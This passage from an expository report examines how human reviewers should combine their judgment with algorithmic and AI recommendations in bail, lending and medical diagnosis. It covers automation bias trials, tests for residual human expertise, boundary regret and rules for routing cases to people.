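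**Confidence scores** did better in a trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the researchers had planted serious errors in the advice for three of the cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a confidence rating and a traffic light based on three other AI models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher. The trial tested the cues together, so we can't tell which one helped, and a mistake shared by all three models might still get a green light. Rajpurkar found that radiologists performed worse with advice from an uncertain AI, and suggests showing AI advice only when the clinician is unsure.

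**Training** did not prevent automation bias in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial with 44 physicians. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult ChatGPT's advice on six cases. Physicians whose advice contained errors in three of the cases scored 14 percentage points lower, after adjustment, than those who received error-free advice. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether training reduced the effect of the errors.

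Kahn and colleagues found that 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, were less prone to automation bias than similar members of the public. The cadets' training in AI and military decisions may be the reason, but the researchers did not assign it at random, so the cadets may also differ from the public in other ways.

Telling people how each case turned out, a simple form of training, backfired in Green and Chen's experiment. Each outcome either happened or didn't, and participants began to predict probabilities close to 0 or 100 per cent. In the bail task, the share of predictions that matched the risk score fell from 43 per cent on the first case to an average of 26 per cent afterwards. A loan officer who sees a borrower default after a predicted risk of 10 per cent could also start making predictions that are too extreme.

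People made their best predictions in Green and Chen's experiment when they **decided before seeing the algorithm's score**. This also reduced the racial gap in how far they departed from the score, from 2.3 to 0.6 percentage points. Part of the benefit came from practice, because seeing the score on earlier cases improved their first guesses on later ones.

Doctors gained less from this order in *From Tool to Teammate*, a trial by Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025). Seventy clinicians diagnosed cases with an AI that gave its opinion either before or after theirs. Overall scores were similar, at 85 per cent with the AI first and 82 per cent with the clinician first. On the final diagnosis and next steps, clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first did 8.9 per cent better. The advice contained no planted errors, so the trial provides little evidence about which order better protects against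 a wrong answer. Chanda's physicians all answered before seeing CORA's advice, yet they still switched from a right answer to a wrong one in about a third of the cases where that was possible.

Everett's trial also had trouble keeping the clinicians' opinions separate from the AI's. Clinicians who decided first pasted their answers into the AI along with the case. Its instructions were to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but the transcripts suggested that it did not always do so. An AI that has seen the reviewer's answer may repeat the reviewer's mistake and make it look like an independent second opinion.

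## What does the reviewer know that the system does not, and how should it enter the decision?

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl imagined a formula that gives a 90 per cent chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. If the family doctor then reports that the professor has just broken a leg, any sensible person would abandon that estimate. Researchers still use *broken leg* for a rare fact that nearly decides the outcome but was never among the formula's inputs.

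The example is persuasive because a doctor has confirmed the injury and its effect on the evening is obvious. The formula's designers also had a good reason to leave it out, since too few people in their data would have had a broken leg for them to estimate its effect.

Most extra information is weaker than this, and reviewers tend to see broken legs where there are none. Meehl, Robyn Dawes and David Faust argued in 1989 that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions. These false alarms can easily cancel the benefit of a real discovery. Suppose the lending desk's system recommends approving 100 applicants, each with an estimated 10 per cent risk of default. One has just lost her job, so her real risk is 90 per cent. The officer spots this, but also sees warning signs in ten other applicants that turn out to mean nothing. Refusing the first applicant saves the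 bank 3.5 units on average, but refusing the other ten costs it half a unit each, or 5 in all. Together, the officer's eleven refusals lose the bank an average of 1.5 units.

One reason for the false alarms is that people overrate what they know. In a fact-checking experiment, Agarwal and Moehring (2025) found that people gave AI predictions too little weight, more because they were overconfident in their own information than because they had a low opinion of the AI. If that is true of other reviewers, telling them how accurate the system is would address the smaller part of the problem.

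### What the better bail judges looked at

The mid-Atlantic bail study, in which about a tenth of judges did better than the risk tool, contains some of the best evidence on which extra information helps. Angelova and colleagues divided the judges into a stronger group, who were more likely to beat the tool, and a weaker group. They then trained a model to imitate each group's release decisions using only the tool's inputs. The two models performed almost identically, which suggests that both groups used those inputs similarly. But the stronger judges did better than the model of their decisions, and the weaker judges did worse than theirs. Information from outside the tool seems to have helped the stronger group and misled the weaker one.

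Twenty-eight of the judges also rated the importance of 19 factors in deciding whether to set money bail. The stronger judges were 16 percentage points more likely to rate factors related to mental health, substance abuse and finances highly. They were 19 points less likely to rate demographic factors highly, mainly because they put less weight on race. With so few judges, both differences are only about twice their standard errors, and judges may not describe their own reasoning accurately.

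Court records also support this. The weaker judges were much less likely than the stronger ones to release defendants who had no telephone number or an out-of-state address, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were more likely to release defendants whose written report included an aggravating factor, such as posing a threat to others, although such factors did predict misconduct.

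The clearest example of noise comes from cases heard just after an unrelated defendant, out on release, was arrested for a homicide or another serious violent crime. Usually a different judge had released that person, so the arrest gave almost no information about the next defendant. Yet the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the following four shifts, while the stronger judges' rate barely moved. Across all judges, the rate fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and by less than one point for white defendants. Misconduct among the people released did not fall measurably.

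The stronger judges may have done better partly because they knew what a defendant needed, and not only because they predicted better. They were 9 percentage points more likely to impose drug and alcohol conditions and 13 points more likely to order supervision before trial. Those orders would have improved their results if treatment and supervision prevent misconduct.

### Testing whether experts know something extra

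An expert can be less accurate than a system and still know something useful that the system lacks. Suppose an outcome depends on two quantities. The system has only one of them but uses it perfectly. The expert sees both, but notices only whether each is high or low, and is inconsistent from day to day. The system may well be more accurate, even though the expert's opinion contains information that no model could extract from the system's data.

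Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, offer a test that can detect such information. Its null hypothesis is

*Y* ⊥ *Ŷ* | *X*

where *Y* is the outcome, *Ŷ* is the expert's judgment and *X* is the set of inputs available to the system. In words, among cases with the same inputs, the expert's judgment is no help in predicting the outcome. The test has four steps:

1. Pair cases whose inputs are identical, or as close as possible.
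2. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, swap the expert's two judgments and leave the outcomes where they are.
3. Count the errors in the shuffled data.
4. Repeat the shuffle many times and see how often it does as well as the expert really did.

If the expert's judgment adds information beyond the inputs, shuffling judgments between matched patients removes that information and errors rise. Otherwise, accuracy should stay about the same, because it doesn't matter which of two matched patients received which judgment.

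In a hypothetical example, a doctor sees ten pairs of emergency patients, and the two patients in each pair have identical inputs. The doctor admits one patient from each pair and sends the other home, and only one of the two turns out to need the hospital. The doctor chooses correctly in nine pairs and wrongly in one, which makes two errors because both patients in that pair got the wrong decision. Randomly swapping the decisions within pairs would produce ten errors on average, and two or fewer only 11 times in 1,024, so luck is an unlikely explanation for the doctor's result. Pairs in which the doctor treated both patients alike, or both had the same outcome, don't affect the test, because swapping their decisions leaves the number of errors unchanged.

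Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three US hospitals with bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors there can use the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which adds up points for measurements such as blood pressure and haemoglobin. The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient then needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days, and a discharge as correct if the patient neither died nor returned within 30 days. The doctors' decisions were correct for 55 per cent of patients. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been correct for 60 per cent, and would have caught 98 per cent of the serious cases, compared with the doctors' 99 per cent.

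The swap test showed that the doctors knew something the rule did not, although accuracy alone might have led the hospitals to replace the doctors' decision with the rule. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, swapping the doctors' decisions within each pair would have added errors in 42 pairs and removed them in only two. None of the 1,000 random shuffles did as well as the doctors' actual decisions. One possible reason is that the score leaves out blood-thinning drugs, which make severe bleeding more likely and which a doctor can ask about.

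This is strong evidence that the doctors had useful extra information, but weak evidence about how much it helped. Only 44 of the 1,000 pairs were informative, partly because the doctors admitted 86 per cent of patients. The test also can't show what the extra information was. If it was mostly about blood thinners, the hospitals could add a question about them to the score, and the doctors' advantage might shrink.

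The test needs outcomes for cases decided either way, so a bank could not use it on loan refusals because of the selective labels problem. These hospitals could see whether discharged patients came back. The test also requires that the decision not change the outcome much. In these hospitals, a specialist usually decided whether an admitted patient needed urgent treatment, which reduced the decision's effect on the outcome but did not remove it.

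### Using human judgment where a model sees no difference

Exact matching works with a few simple inputs, but no two X-rays are identical. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, get around this by grouping cases that look the same to a whole set of models. Within such a group, no model in the set makes predictions that are more than weakly related to the outcome. The method then uses past cases to fit a separate formula for each group:

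prediction = *a* + *b* × (human judgment)

If human judgments are unrelated to outcomes in a group, *b* is zero and the judgments don't affect the prediction. Suppose half the patients in a group are ill and the models can't distinguish them from the healthy half. A model can do no better than predict a 50 per cent chance of illness for everyone, which gives an average squared error of 0.25. Now suppose a doctor says "ill" for 70 per cent of the ill patients and 30 per cent of the healthy ones. The formula will predict a 70 per cent chance of illness when the doctor says "ill" and 30 per cent otherwise. The error falls to 0.21, even though the doctor is wrong about three patients in ten.

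The researchers tried this approach on 500 chest X-rays, using eight leading models from a public competition. For atelectasis, a partly or fully collapsed lung, the radiologists and the models were about equally accurate overall. But all eight models gave a positive result for the same 148 patients, nearly 30 per cent of the total. Some of those patients were healthy, and the radiologists could often identify them. One radiologist correctly cleared 43 per cent of the healthy patients in this group but missed 16 per cent of the ill ones.

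Whether a hospital would want that trade depends on how much harm a missed case does. The radiologists' advantage may also be partly an artefact, because the "right" answer was the majority vote of five other radiologists, who may share their habits. The radiologists saw only the X-ray and had no extra information about the patient, so they must have read the same image differently, which a better model might learn to do.

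A second experiment is closer to the broken-leg case. People guessed from photographs whether groups had solved an escape-room puzzle. The model received only 33 features taken from each photograph, such as the number of people and their ages. It was right 72 per cent of the time, against 67 per cent for the best-performing set of participants, but people's guesses still helped to predict success among photographs that the model rated alike.

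### Five routes into the decision

Once we know that reviewers have useful information, we still have to decide how they should use it. Suppose the lending desk's system estimates that an applicant has a 25 per cent risk of default and recommends refusal because the bank's action threshold is 20 per cent. The applicant then shows the loan officer a signed contract for a better-paid job that starts next month. This information could affect the decision in at least five ways.

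| Route | Consistency | Speed | Traceability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the decision | Officers may weigh the same fact differently | Immediate | Shows the disagreement, but the reason only if the officer writes it down |
| Adjust the score | One threshold for everyone, but adjustments vary in size | Fast | Shows how much the officer thought the fact mattered |
| Record the fact and recompute | The same fact counts equally for everyone | Fast, if the system has a field for it | Leaves a specific entry that someone can check |
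| Combine two estimates by formula | The same weights apply every time | Requires a human estimate for each case | Keeps both estimates, but perhaps not the fact |
| Correct the data and retrain | All later applicants get the same treatment | Usually too late for this applicant | Good for changes to the data, poor for their effect on one case |

An officer who **replaces the decision** approves the loan directly. This works for any fact, however unusual, so it is the natural choice for a true "broken leg" (a rare, decisive fact that the system lacks). But it doesn't show whether the officer disagrees with the estimate or with the bank's threshold.

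**Adjusting the score** separates those two judgments. The officer lowers the estimate from 25 to 15 per cent, and the bank approves the application under its usual threshold. The bank can later check whether about 15 per cent of the applicants whose estimates were lowered to that level defaulted. The main danger is counting a fact twice, so the officer should not lower the estimate because of the new salary if the system's data already include it.

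If the officer **records the fact and recomputes**, they enter the new salary in the application and the system returns, say, 14 per cent. The officer accepts the new recommendation, so there is no override. This is the most consistent way to handle a fact that comes up often, but it can't handle one the designers never anticipated. An officer who wants a particular answer could also keep changing the inputs until the system returns it. Requiring a copy of the contract would make that harder.

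Angelova and colleagues suggest a version of this route for bail, building the information that stronger judges use into the tool. Judging by their own results, the tool may still capture little of that information. The weaker judges raised misconduct by 3.5 percentage points relative to the tool. The predictable part of how they used the tool's inputs explained 0.7 points of this, and adding the facts that the researchers could code from the written reports raised the explained part only to 1.0. These estimates are imprecise, but most of what separated good judgment from bad was apparently not in the inputs or the coded facts, or not in a form that a model could use.

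To **combine two estimates by formula**, the bank asks for the officer's own estimate and takes a weighted average of it and the system's. Suppose the officer estimates 10 per cent and the system 25, and the formula gives the officer a weight of 30 per cent and the system 70. The combined estimate is 0.7 × 25 + 0.3 × 10, or 20.5 per cent, and the bank refuses the loan. The weights suit the average case, but here they dilute unusually good evidence. In another case, the same formula would protect an applicant from the officer's hunch. Alur and colleagues' 2024 method improves on a single fixed weight by fitting different weights for different groups of cases, but it cannot detect that the officer has a signed contract in this one.

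**Correcting the data and retraining** helps later applicants. It makes sense if the same gap keeps appearing, such as missing information about new jobs. The bank would need records of the missing fact for many borrowers, and would have to wait to see which of them default. Retraining is unlikely to help with a fact that turns up once in ten thousand applications.

An officer can combine the routes, for example by adjusting today's score and recording the contract so that the bank can later decide whether the system needs a field for it.

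### Asking people only for what they can add

The way an organisation asks for a reviewer's knowledge affects how useful the answer is. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* (Ibrahim, Kim and Tong, 2021) compares asking a person for a complete forecast with asking how much the algorithm should change its forecast to account for information that only the person has. In both cases, the answer is an input to the algorithm, which makes the final prediction.

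Suppose an algorithm predicts that a shop will sell 100 umbrellas, and the manager knows about a festival that should add 20. To give a complete forecast, the manager must also estimate ordinary sales from the same history the algorithm used. That estimate may be 90 one day and 110 the next, so the forecast could be anywhere from 110 to 130. If the manager instead gives only an adjustment to the algorithm's forecast, it is "add 20", which leaves out the manager's inconsistent reading of the sales history.

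Ibrahim and colleagues proved in simplified models that this kind of random error makes asking for the adjustment more accurate. The advantage grows as people use the information they share with the algorithm less consistently, but shrinks as they use their private information less consistently, since the adjustment contains that error too. For a perfectly consistent person, the two questions work equally well. Experiments with students and online workers supported these predictions.

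People who make the final prediction themselves often don't separate the two kinds of information. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026) describe what they call naïve advice-weighting, in which people average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using much the same weights whether or not they know something the algorithm doesn't.

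Suppose a shop manager always averages an algorithm's sales forecast with their own. For one product, the algorithm correctly predicts 100 sales, and the manager, who has no extra information, guesses 80. The average is 90, which is worse than the algorithm's forecast. For another product, the algorithm again predicts 100, but the manager knows about a large order and correctly expects 140. The average is 120, which makes only half the correction needed. The manager should have kept the algorithm's forecast for the first product and used their own for the second.

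In an online experiment, participants predicted demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help. Balakrishnan and colleagues found that participants' habit of averaging their own predictions with the algorithm's increased error by 20 to 61 per cent. In a second experiment, showing people which features the algorithm used reduced error by 25 per cent, even though they could not see how it combined them. In a third, encouraging people to stop averaging and to depart from the algorithm only because of their private information reduced error by 34 per cent.

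Explaining the risk score did not help Green and Chen's participants, probably because they had little information to add to it. A list of the algorithm's inputs is useful to someone who knows a relevant fact, such as the festival or the job contract, and can check whether the list includes it.

Reminding people about gaps in a model's data may not be enough. In *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables*, Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2023) prompted participants to consider relevant facts missing from a model's data. The prompts changed how participants used the model's output but did not necessarily improve their predictions. In Balakrishnan's more successful third experiment, people were also told what to do with the information.

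### Counting the same evidence twice

Radiologists also have trouble combining their knowledge with a system's. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that contextual information improved radiologists' performance on average, while AI predictions did not. A hospital with a limited budget might therefore do more good by giving radiologists patients' histories than by buying another model.

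Agarwal and colleagues attribute the disappointing result for AI to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight, and they ignored the overlap between its information and their own. A radiologist and an AI may both react to the same shadow on an X-ray, so their agreement is not two independent pieces of evidence.

A reviewer who counts the same evidence twice can make a large error. Suppose a patient has a 10 per cent chance of a disease before a scan, or odds of 1 to 9. The scan shows a shadow that is six times as common in ill patients as in healthy ones, which raises the odds to 6 to 9, or 40 per cent. If the AI's warning is based only on that shadow, it adds no new evidence. A radiologist who treats it as independent evidence of the same strength will multiply the odds by six again and get 36 to 9, or 80 per cent.

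Economists call this mistake *correlation neglect*. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) studies it with a mathematical model of a person who has private information, receives an AI recommendation and may combine the two badly. In the model, assistance can make decisions better or worse. A bank could reduce the problem by telling its officers which facts the score already includes, the remedy that worked in Balakrishnan's second experiment.

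The radiology team went further and found that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, it is best to give most cases to either a radiologist or the AI alone, and only rarely to a radiologist with AI assistance. Agarwal and Moehring's fact-checking experiment led to a similar policy, in which the AI decides the cases where it is confident and people decide the rest with its prediction in view. Showing people the prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of dividing up the cases.

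Like any rule that sends only low-confidence cases to people, this one would leave the system's confident mistakes unreviewed. Meehl's formula was 90 per cent sure about the professor, so his case would probably not have been reviewed. Fact-checkers probably come across few facts as decisive as his broken leg, so the experiment can't show how much this would matter in a hospital or a court. An organisation that divides cases by confidence would still need a way for someone with a decisive fact to reopen an automated case.

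Designers can also choose recommendations to suit what the reviewer is likely to know. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, asked online participants to make 25 hiring decisions about imaginary applicants, and randomly varied the algorithm that advised them. A recommendation changes nothing if the person would have made the same choice anyway or will ignore it, so the most accurate advice is not always the most useful. The best-performing algorithm was designed on the assumption that people follow advice only when they are unsure. Participants who used it did better than both people without advice and the best algorithm alone, which is rare in this field. The applicants in this experiment were much simpler than real ones, and a real employer would first have to learn what its managers know and when they are unsure.

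## When is an override worth making?

Extra information justifies an override when it changes the best decision, not just the estimate. At the lending desk, a repaid loan earns the bank 1 unit and a default costs it 4, so lending is the better decision only when the risk of default is below 20 per cent. A new fact about an applicant therefore justifies an override only if it moves the estimated risk across that threshold.

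Suppose the system estimates a 24 per cent risk of default and recommends refusal. The officer then finds that the applicant has paid her rent on time for two years, which is information the system doesn't use. Among the bank's past borrowers with similar scores, those who defaulted were half as likely to have such a record as those who repaid. The rent record therefore halves the odds of default from 24 to 76 to 12 to 76, which is a risk of 12/88, or 13.6 per cent. At that risk, approving the loan earns the bank 1 − 5 × 0.136, or about 0.32 units on average. Refusing earns nothing, so the officer should override.

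If the system had estimated 45 per cent, the same rent record would lower the risk to 29 per cent. That is a larger fall in percentage points, but the bank would still lose 0.45 units on average by approving, so the refusal should stand. A good rent record can justify reversing a refusal only if the system's estimate is below 33 per cent.

Doctors use the same reasoning to decide whether to test. *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB* describes two patients whose probability of tuberculosis is high enough to justify treatment before any test. A negative result lowers the first patient's probability below the treatment threshold, so the doctor withholds the drugs. The second patient starts from a higher probability, and the same result leaves it above the threshold, so the doctor may as well treat that patient without testing.

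### Deciding whether to look

Officers usually have to decide whether to look for a fact before they know what they will find. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* (Böttcher and Felder, 2025) calculates the net benefit of a medical test as the value of its information minus its cost and any harm to the patient. A bank can calculate the net benefit of a review in the same way.

Suppose 60 per cent of applicants who would repay have a good rent record, compared with 30 per cent of those who would default. If the officer checks the rent record of the applicant with an estimated risk of 24 per cent, there is a 53 per cent chance that it is good. An override gains 0.32 units when the record is good, so checking gains about 0.17 units on average. Checking can also lead the officer to reverse an approval, because the lack of a good record raises the risk.

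| System's estimate | Risk with a good rent record | Risk without one | Average gain from looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 4% | 13% | 0 |
| 16% | 9% | 25% | 0.11 |
| 20% | 11% | 30% | 0.24 |
| 24% | 14% | 36% | 0.17 |
| 45% | 29% | 59% | 0 |

The gain from checking is greatest when the estimate is at the action threshold and falls on both sides, as Böttcher and Felder show for medical tests. If checking a rent record takes 0.05 units of the officer's time, it is worth doing for applicants with estimates between about 14 and 31 per cent. If it takes more than 0.24 units, it is never worth doing. Once the officer has checked, that time is already spent and shouldn't affect the decision to override.

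### Boundary regret

Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, turn this idea into a measure they call *boundary regret*:

boundary regret = (value of the best action) − (value of the system's action)

Both values use the estimate after the reviewer has added information. For the applicant whose risk fell from 24 to 13.6 per cent, the boundary regret is 0.32 units, because approval is worth 0.32 and the system's refusal is worth zero. For the applicant whose risk fell from 45 to 29 per cent, the regret is zero, because refusal is still the best action.

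Shah and colleagues prove that the value of consulting a person about a case equals the expected boundary regret, calculated before anyone knows what the person will contribute. For example, the system recommends approving the applicant with a 16 per cent risk, which is worth 0.2 units. If the officer checks the rent record, the estimate has a 55 per cent chance of falling to 8.7 per cent and a 45 per cent chance of rising to 25 per cent. The two results average 16 per cent, because looking at rent records doesn't change how many applicants default. An officer who checked and then approved everyone would therefore still earn 0.2 units on average. The check helps only when the estimate rises to 25 per cent and the officer refuses, which avoids an average loss of 0.25 units. Since the estimate rises 45 per cent of the time, the check is worth 0.11 units.

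This is a form of an old result in decision theory. Shah and colleagues add a way to use it to judge whether a particular reviewer's knowledge would change a particular decision. They tested it on 500 chest X-rays with an AI model and five radiologists, who looked for five conditions, giving 25 radiologist-condition pairs. For each pair, they treated the majority vote of the other four radiologists as the right answer. They estimated how much each radiologist's answer should change the model's probability, then applied three sets of costs. For each set, they looked at the 10% of cases where the radiologist and the model disagreed most.

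| Costs of errors | Action threshold | Strongest disagreements with zero boundary regret |
|---|---|---|
| Both errors equally bad | 50% | 11.2% |
| Missed disease five times as bad | 17% | 28.3% |
| False alarm five times as bad | 83% | 97.4% |

The model, the radiologists and their answers were the same each time. When both errors were equally bad, the radiologists' most informative answers tended to have the most boundary regret in all 25 pairs. When a false alarm was five times as bad as a miss, 18 of the 25 pairs had no boundary regret. A hospital could therefore test for extra information, correctly conclude that its radiologists know something the model doesn't, and still gain almost nothing by asking them.

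The 97.4 per cent figure is deliberately extreme. It assumes that a false alarm is five times worse than a missed disease, an assumption few hospitals would make. The researchers chose that weighting because few of the model's estimates lay near the resulting threshold. The method also depends on good probability estimates. In one simulation, distorting the model's estimates made the method show a benefit from review in about half of the cases where there was none.

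### Choosing which cases reach a person

An organisation that can't review every case needs a rule for choosing which ones to review. The simplest is a confidence cut-off, where the system decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a person. Computer scientists call this *selective prediction*. The basic theory dates from 1970, when C. K. Chow worked out how to balance making errors against declining to answer.

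Raising the confidence cut-off should make the system more accurate on the cases it keeps. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) proves that this always happens only if the system is never more accurate within a range of confidence than above it. In tests on film recommendations, online shopping and hospital data, cut-offs worked well when the main problem was too little data. They worked badly when film viewers' tastes changed over time and confidence was measured by the number of past ratings. Raising the cut-off then reduced accuracy as often as holding back cases at random did. A bank could have the same problem with a customer of twenty years who has just changed careers, because the long record makes the estimate look safe.

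Routing by score has produced good results in breast screening. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial of 105,915 women in which two radiologists read the scans with the highest AI risk score and one read the rest. Normally, two radiologists read every scan. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women under the new arrangement, against 5.0 under the usual one, and that reading work fell by 44 per cent. The radiologists also saw the AI's findings, so the routing may not explain all of the improvement.

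That cut-off still leaves many cancers with only one reader. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* looked back at cancers diagnosed between screening rounds and found that only about 45 per cent had received the top score at screening. Some of the others may not have been visible then, so a second reader might not have caught them.

Low confidence is also a poor reason to hand a case to a person who is just as unsure as the system. *Learning to defer* tries to solve this by comparing the two. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives the basic rule that a case should go to the person when the person is more likely to be right than the system. If the system has a 60 per cent chance of being right and the person has 55, the system should keep the case despite its low confidence. If the system has 90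 per cent and the person has 97, the person should decide, provided the improvement is worth their time.

*System Switch* (2026) shows what can happen without this comparison, although both decision-makers were AI models. A fast model passed its least confident decisions to a slower reasoning model. When the slower model was the weaker of the two, the combination was never more accurate than the fast model alone.

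Learning to defer can't make full use of a reviewer's extra information, because the software that assigns the cases has no access to it. Suppose a group of cases look identical to the software, and the system is right in 80 per cent of them. In three cases out of ten, the reviewer knows something useful and is right 95 per cent of the time. In the other seven, the reviewer is right 60 per cent of the time. The reviewer's average is 70.5 per cent, so the software gives every case to the system. Giving the reviewer only the three in ten where they know something useful would raise accuracy from 80 to 84.5 per cent, but the software can't identify those cases. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that training cannot remove this problem while the information stays hidden from the software. Letting reviewers ask for cases could partly solve it.

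When the system and the person each estimate a probability, following whichever is more confident can do worse than the less accurate of the two, even if both are calibrated. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove this in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*. An invented example with 15 patients shows how.

| Patients | Truth | System's probability of illness | Doctor's probability of illness |
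|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ill | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | Healthy | 83% | 33% |
| 2 | Healthy | 33% | 83% |
| 1 | Ill | 33% | 33% |

The system and the doctor are both calibrated. The system gives 12 patients an 83 per cent chance of being ill, and 10 of them are ill. The same is true of the doctor. Each alone is right about 12 of the 15 patients. They disagree about four, and each time one is 83 per cent sure that the patient is ill while the other is 67 per cent sure that the patient is healthy. Following the more confident one gives the wrong answer for all four, so the combination is right about only 10 of the 15.

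The hospital could do much better if it had records of past disagreements. They would show that patients are healthy when the system and the doctor disagree, and a rule based on this would get 14 of the 15 right. Without such records, Peng and colleagues find that the only safe way to share the decision is to let one party decide and the other override only when certain, which in practice means correcting obvious errors. Being 95 per cent sure isn't enough, because a party that is right 95 per cent of the time overall may be right much less often when the other disagrees.

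Shah and colleagues compared several ways of choosing which X-rays to send to a radiologist who had time for only one in ten. They treated both kinds of error as equally bad and a right decision as worth 1 unit. Choosing by expected boundary regret gained an average of 0.088 units per X-ray, compared with 0.074 for choosing the cases where the model was least certain. Choosing those where the radiologist would add the most information gained 0.046, not much better than the 0.039 from choosing at random. Two versions of learning to defer gained 0.029 and 0.080, so the choice of method matters when there are only a few hundred past cases to learn from.

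When a missed disease was five times as bad as a false alarm, simply choosing the X-rays closest to the action threshold did almost as well as choosing by boundary regret. Choosing by the model's uncertainty did worse, because it picked cases near 50 per cent when the threshold was 17 per cent. Misjudging how bad each error is can therefore send reviewers to the wrong cases. When the researchers chose one X-ray in ten as if both errors were equally bad, they picked none of the X-rays they would have picked with the correct weighting.

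All of these methods need people to judge some cases before the organisation can safely automate others. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) studies rules for deciding whether to release an AI's answer or pass it to an expert, and derives a minimum amount of expert checking that such rules require.

### When the system predicts better

A system that predicts better than the reviewer on average can still be wrong about an applicant whose rent record it has never seen, but improving the system makes such cases rarer. A better system may already use the rent record, and then the officer's discovery adds nothing. Its estimates may also be further from the threshold, so that only a very strong fact can reverse the decision. Shah and colleagues repeated their analysis with highly accurate AI models that sorted pictures of everyday things. In about 95 per cent of the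 strongest disagreements, the person's answer would not have changed the best decision, whichever of the three sets of costs they used.

In the mathematical model by Amin and colleagues, a person who combined the AI's information perfectly with their own would always add something. But if people count shared evidence twice, the AI does better alone once it passes a certain level of ability, which suggests when to stop asking for human judgment altogether. If the person and the AI have mostly the same information, the AI reaches that level as soon as it is better than the person. If they share less, it has to be better by some margin.

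An organisation often can't tell whether a person or an AI system makes better decisions, so it has to choose whose decision is the default. Ben-Michael and colleagues choose the person's. Their rule follows the system only in types of case where it would do better even on the least favourable reading of the evidence. In Dane County, this meant following the bail tool only for defendants with fairly high risk scores and a warning of violence, which lowered the worst-case error rate by only 0.4 percentage points. A bank with strong evidence that its system outperforms its officers could make the system's decision the default and require evidence for each override.

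### Grounds that do not depend on better prediction

A reviewer may have good reason to override a system even if they can't predict better than it does. There are at least four such reasons, and some weaken more than others as the system improves.

**Wrong input data** can justify an override. A loan officer who knows that the system has counted someone else's bankruptcy against an applicant has reason to distrust its estimate, even if the officer is a poor forecaster and the system is accurate when its data are correct. Correcting the entry is usually better, so an override makes sense only if the correction would come too late and the error is large enough to change the best decision. This reason still applies however accurate the system becomes, but it requires evidence of an error. If an applicant's recorded income merely looks too low, the officer should ask for payslips before approving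 the loan.

**A case outside the tested population.** Suppose the bank tested its system on salaried employees and the applicant is a fisherman who earns most of his money in summer. The test results don't show how accurate the system is for him, which is a reason to distrust it. But the officer may never have dealt with a fisherman either, so the officer's judgment may be no better. The officer should look for more information or ask a colleague who knows the trade.

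The system's confidence may not show that a case is unusual. Software trained to spot exceptions is unreliable too. Doku found that such software scored about 0.62 on new data, compared with 0.71 on the data used to train it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The bank would do better to list the groups and periods its tests covered. If the bank later tests the system on fishermen and finds that it predicts better than the officers, this reason for overriding it no longer applies to fishermen.

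An override is worth making when the system's decision is unlawful. Suppose the law forbids a bank to count pension income against applicants, but the system does so and refuses a pensioner a loan. The refusal would be unlawful even if pensioners did default more often, so better prediction wouldn't weaken the objection. The expected-gain criterion doesn't apply, because the bank may not break the law for 0.3 units of profit. The officer could still misunderstand the law, so doubtful cases should go to someone who knows it. The bank also has to repair the system, since other pensioners will have the same problem. Officers can't be the only safeguard, because some kinds of discrimination become visible only when someone compares many decisions.

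**A legitimate aim missing from the system's objective.** A system can estimate a risk perfectly and still recommend the wrong action for someone with different priorities. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, include a patient's values in the threshold for treatment:

threshold = (*v* × harm of treatment) / (share of disease harm that treatment prevents × harm of the disease)

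Here *v* is how heavily the patient weighs the harm of treatment compared with the harm of the disease. Suppose treatment seriously harms 1 per cent of patients, while the untreated disease seriously harms 20 per cent of those who have it, and treatment halves that risk. A patient who weighs both harms equally has a threshold of 0.01/(0.5 × 0.2), or 10 per cent. A patient who weighs the harm of treatment twice as heavily has a threshold of 20 per cent. If both have a 15 per cent chance of having the disease, the first should accept treatment and the second should decline it, even if that estimate is perfectly accurate.

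An aim missing from the AI's objective justifies an override only if it is legitimate. In the hiring model by McLaughlin and Spiess, managers may reject good applicants because of private preferences that the company doesn't share. A loan officer who refuses loans to protect a personal record has the same problem. If the bank wants to accept more risk to help new farmers, it should change the threshold for all of them, so that their loans don't depend on which officer they meet. Fear of side effects varies between patients, so a doctor would still have to ask about it and sometimes override the AI's recommendation.

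## What forms can an override rule take, and how have they worked?

An organisation that knows what justifies an override still has to decide who may make one and what they must show. Its rule can take at least eight forms.

| Rule | Instruction to the reviewer | Example |
|---|---|---|
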